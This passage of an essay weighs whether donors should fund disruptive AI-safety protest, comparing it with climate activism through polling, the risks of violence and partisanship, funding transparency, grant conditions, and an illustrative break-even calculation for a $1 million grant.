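AI protest appears to have no intermediary comparable to the Climate Emergency Fund. The Future of Life Institute makes grants, but it also campaigns for its own positions on AI policy, and protest is only part of what it supports. For now, a donor who wants to support AI protest has to vet the groups alone or trust what they write about themselves.

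## Where the climate record applies to AI donors and where it does not

The climate record comes from campaigns whose opponents, allies and deadlines differed from those of AI protest. Public opinion makes disruption look like a better use of money for AI than it was for climate, but the weakness of moderate groups and the risk of violence make it look worse. The choice of targets and the shortage of time each give donors reasons both for and against funding it.

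### A worried public with other priorities

A poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, while 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. People who hold these views may still oppose a pause.

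AI matters less to people than these figures suggest. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia want more careful development, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". He gives no figure for how highly they rank it. In an older GlobeScan poll of 31 countries and territories, 64% of people called climate change a very serious global challenge, and only 26% said the same of AI. Charlie Harrison's *Go mobilize* (2023), a study of what AI campaigners can learn from protests against genetically modified (GM) crops, cites a survey in which under 0.5% of Americans named AI as the top political issue. Both AI figures predate the AI accidents of summer 2026 and are probably too low now.

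Wide agreement and low priority together strengthen the case for disruption, which is better at raising an issue's salience than at changing minds. But AI companies' accidents also raise the issue's salience, at no cost to donors, as the rise in PauseAI's sign-ups showed.

The protest groups also campaign mainly on extinction, the harm that seems least likely to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. In a preregistered trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores.

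| AI harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index appears to set the most mobilising harm at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers acted. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial compared messages, not tactics, and nobody appears to have published an experiment on disruptive AI protest. In its Manifund funding appeal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab said there was "virtually no empirical research" on mobilising people around AI governance.

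Opponents of data centres have won a great deal by lawful means, which weakens the claim that only disruption gets results. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, over 800 community groups in 49 US states were organising against data centres by spring 2026, and local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with 1,800 signatures ended a project. These groups mostly object to water use, noise and electricity bills, though, and a company that loses one site can look for another.

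### Moderate groups that few people know

AI safety has no public figure like Greta Thunberg (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) and no moderate group as well known as Friends of the Earth, the charity whose support rose after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25. A radical AI group is therefore less likely to make a moderate one look better.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate. He thinks such separation is very unlikely in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. He recalls how much the field suffered after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had helped fund it, and expects visible protest to attract more coverage than his fall did.

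Some moderates are still effective with politicians. A three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. A minister under pressure from protesters would therefore have someone more acceptable to deal with. But a badly chosen disruption could damage those relationships, which depend on very few people. On balance, the weakness of the moderates counts against funding disruption, especially for donors who already fund the moderates.

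### Companies whose leaders want to slow down

Several leaders of AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, whereas oil companies never asked the British government to stop issuing licences. Anthropic has also argued that the world should have the option of pausing frontier development. A blockade outside such a company's office is unlikely to reveal that protesters and executives disagree about the danger, and the executives can reply that they would slow down if their competitors did.

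Protests may be more useful if they target officials who could make every company slow down, though President Trump opposes slowing because he fears China would gain an advantage. Targeting officials also avoids alienating sympathetic staff inside the labs, which Harrison identified in 2023 as a risk of confrontation. He also doubted that campaigns against the companies would stop AI development, because AI developers are less sensitive to short-term profit than biotechnology firms were.

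Politicians who accept money from the AI industry give protesters another target. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports pro-AI candidates, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Activists could interrupt a politician who accepts this money, much as Climate Defiance interrupted members of the Biden administration, and the choice of target would make the reason for the protest clear. So although the case for blockading AI offices is weaker than it was for oil terminals, the case for confronting politicians is at least as strong as it was for climate.

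### A shorter deadline

Almost five years passed between Just Stop Oil's demand for a licensing ban and the bill that would make it law. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took two decades to win its first major law. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait that long. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions, also concludes from the climate movement's struggle against governments and corporations that "we likely do not have time for slow going."

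Disruption can attract attention within a day, which is an advantage when time is short. However, Extinction Rebellion's quick results in 2019 depended on officials having a proposal almost ready. A short deadline also makes mistakes more damaging, because an AI movement might not have time to recover from them. Support for Germany's climate movement was still falling nine months after Last Generation dissolved.

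The deadline is therefore a better reason to fund organisations early than to fund disruption in particular. A group with trained organisers can respond to an accident in the week it happens.

### A higher risk of violence

Climate funders did not have to answer for anything like the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over shots fired at the house, then released them pending investigation. Transformer found many people outside the AI world celebrating the firebombing online, some under what appeared to be their real names.

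A peaceful group can decide whom it names, even though it cannot control who reads its posts. Protests at executives' homes, or campaigns that present one person as the cause of human extinction, carry risks that a sit-in at a government building does not. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who generally supports tactical diversity, warned in Transformer that violence can "bring the whole movement down". This risk is the clearest difference between the two causes, and it is a strong reason not to fund any disruption aimed at individuals.

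### Should donors build a movement at all?

Supporters of confrontation think AI safety advocates have been too polite. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel told those advocates to copy what works for climate activists, which he summarised as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". He argued that nobody in 1970 needed a complete plan for stopping climate change before campaigning. Michaël Trazzi, who later led Stop the AI Race, found a one-day protest too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that activists pressure a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying".

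Harrison's GM study gives this view some historical support. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. European governments then stopped approving new GM crops for about three years. Harrison found no anti-GM demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Small groups got attention with stunts such as occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto while dressed as superheroes.

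The GM protesters also had advantages that AI protesters lack. Green parties sat in several European governments, and shoppers lost little when supermarkets removed GM food. Individual countries could impose their own bans, whereas an AI pause might need several major powers to agree. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had also made people nervous about science and food, though AI protesters now have comparable trigger events. Harrison concluded in 2023 that a lack of political allies outweighed his reasons for optimism. Allies have since become easier to find in Britain, but the AI industry's political spending has grown enormously.

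Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protests made Europe's GM moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely and Britain's 2019 climate policies 40 to 70 points more likely. He spent only two to four hours researching each case and had taken part in AI protests himself. The British estimate looks too high, since ministers had asked for advice on net zero before Extinction Rebellion launched. Both estimates cover whole movements, so they are little help in judging the effect of a single grant.

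Leicht objects to donors organising public concern, not to the concern itself. He argues, in part, that good AI policy changes too quickly for a mass movement to follow. A limit on the computing power used to train a model may look sensible one year and be unworkable two years later, but supporters who marched for it will see any change as a betrayal. Just Stop Oil did not have this problem, because a new oil licence was the same thing in 2026 as in 2022. Stop the AI Race avoids it by naming no technical limit.

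He also fears that other causes will take over the movement. Campaigners need to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and those people may outnumber the ones worried about losing control of AI. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, similarly worries about people with strong feelings and a poor grasp of the facts. Rogers replies that technical experts underestimate the public. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks concern about jobs does not stop people from believing in more extreme dangers.

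Others worry most about partisanship. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, wants to avoid a party split like the one over climate "at all costs". In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and few people thought one party would handle it better than the other. That balance would be easy to lose. British Conservatives used Just Stop Oil's reputation against Labour, and American politicians could use a disruptive AI group in the same way against a party that shares its donors.

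Advocates of lawful mass organising want public pressure without these risks. Wiblin encourages people to talk to friends, post under their own names and contact their representatives. He thinks politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. He argues that if AI became a top national priority, the US government could stop the race without much difficulty, because it depends on only a few thousand experts and a handful of chip factories. PauseAI also uses marches to show politicians how many voters care.

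Lawful AI protest has been small so far. About 300 people attended what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest up to then, too few to show politicians a large bloc of voters. But it has also had very little money. PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, about a tenth of what Just Stop Oil spent in just over two years. AI donors can't yet conclude that lawful organising has failed, so they have less reason to pay for disruption than climate donors had in 2019, after decades of well-funded moderate campaigning.

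Leicht would prefer to fund groups that each speak for a particular set of people, such as artists, workers or the young. His example is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. A donor could follow this advice and still fund peaceful protest by such a group, which would have its own members and a reason to exist without the donor.

### The charge that rich donors manufacture protest

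Critics already accuse AI protesters of being a front. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, applied the word "manufactured" to marches outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. Donors may pay for the organisers and the T-shirts, but they did not invent the concern, since most Americans share it.

Leicht makes a more careful version of the charge. He writes that politicians care about 5,000 protesters less as voters than as a sign of what many others think. If donors recruited those 5,000, the protest is no longer good evidence of wider opinion, and politicians may start to dismiss people who would have protested anyway. He believes genuine opposition helped persuade 99 senators to reject a ban on state AI laws in 2025, and that known donor involvement would have weakened its influence. The climate record partly supports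 him, since critics seized on Aileen Getty's oil fortune.

Money from AI staff makes the charge harder to answer, especially when the donor is anonymous, as Pull the Plug's is. Much more of this money may be coming. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of frontier AI companies to become very rich as the companies go public, and many of them want the government to do more about safety. He warns that if the money flows "too narrowly and visibly", it will raise suspicion and unite opponents.

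Spreading the funding across more donors would help more than hiding it. A group with hundreds of small donors and several named large ones can survive losing any one of them, and a critic cannot describe it as one person's project. Hiding the money would not solve the problem, since a leak would look like proof of a plot. Opponents of regulation also have far more money. Leading the Future reported $75 million, over 100 times PauseAI's total spending. That comparison puts the donors' influence in perspective, but it does not justify hiding their funding.

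### A donor's choices

There are so few AI protest groups that a donor could vet them directly and save the cost of an intermediary. The Climate Emergency Fund's running costs are about $1 million a year, which would exceed the whole budget of most AI groups. An intermediary becomes worthwhile if many donors want to give, because it can vet groups once for all of them and reduce any one person's influence. It should be separate from the funders of AI policy organisations. A foundation that already pays for meetings with ministers is poorly placed to fund a blockade, because its name would be attached to both.

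Giving openly is usually better, since tax filings or leaks may reveal a gift anyway. If a donor who works at an AI company has to stay anonymous, an independent trustee could check their shareholdings, and the group could publish the size of the gift and say that the donor works in the industry.

The case that a donation makes a difference is strongest for seed funding, but seed funding can also create lasting dependence, as it did at Scientist Rebellion. In mid-2026 PauseAI said that it had money only until October, needed $300,000 a year to survive and could expand with about $1 million. A $1 million gift would exceed everything it had spent in three years. Spreading the gift over two or three years, so that it covered a falling share of the group's budget, would give organisers time to find other supporters.

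Conditions work best when the donor and the group agree on them before any protest. A donor can require nonviolence and rule out actions that target homes or named employees or that mainly harm bystanders. Setting general rules like these is legally safer than approving each protest. Harrison advised against sabotaging chip production but thought activists should consider disrupting high-profile AI events. The donor should also ask who can stop an action that breaks the rules, because nobody could at Canning Town.

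Donors need to decide what legal support they will fund before the first arrest. Paying for legal training and defence lawyers helps people who may not understand the risk. Promising to cover everyone's fines is more dangerous, because a tax official could see it as encouraging people to break the law.

Few climate donors seem to have set a rule for when to stop funding a group, and Just Stop Oil carried on for eight months after first declaring victory. An AI donor could agree at the start to end the grant if the group tolerates violence, wins its demand, or has not gained active members after a year. Surveys before and after each major campaign could test whether moderates had lost support. Except after violence, the donor should give several months' notice so that organisers do not suddenly lose their wages.

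### When a $1 million grant would pay

Suppose a donor is considering $1 million for a disruptive AI group. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The donor values the policy the group wants at $200 million, meaning that they would pay that much to secure it. If the protests discredit moderate groups, the donor puts the lost progress at $50 million. The grant breaks even when

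added chance of the policy = (grant + chance of harm × loss) ÷ gain.

The added chance is how much more likely the grant makes the policy. With a 4% chance of harming the moderates, the expected loss is $2 million. The grant must then produce $3 million of expected benefit, by making the policy 1.5 percentage points more likely. The last column of the table shows the result if the moderates' work is worth as much as the policy.

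| Chance of harming moderates | Added chance needed if the loss is $50 million | Added chance needed if the loss is $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 4% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 3 | 10.5 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 20.5 |

In the last column, the size of the grant hardly matters, but the protests must be more likely to win the policy than to wreck the moderates' work. Leicht, who sees expert credibility as one of the field's two main assets, would use that column. Someone who thinks insiders have achieved little that lasts would use the middle one, or an even smaller loss. Much of their disagreement about funding comes from how large a loss they assume.

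Breaking even is also too low a standard if the donor has a better option. Suppose spending the same $1 million on lawful organising would make the policy 1.5 percentage points more likely, with no risk to moderates. That increase is worth $3 million, so a disruptive group with a 4% chance of causing the $50 million loss would have to add 2.5 points to match it. None of the climate studies shows whether disruption adds that much more than lawful organising.
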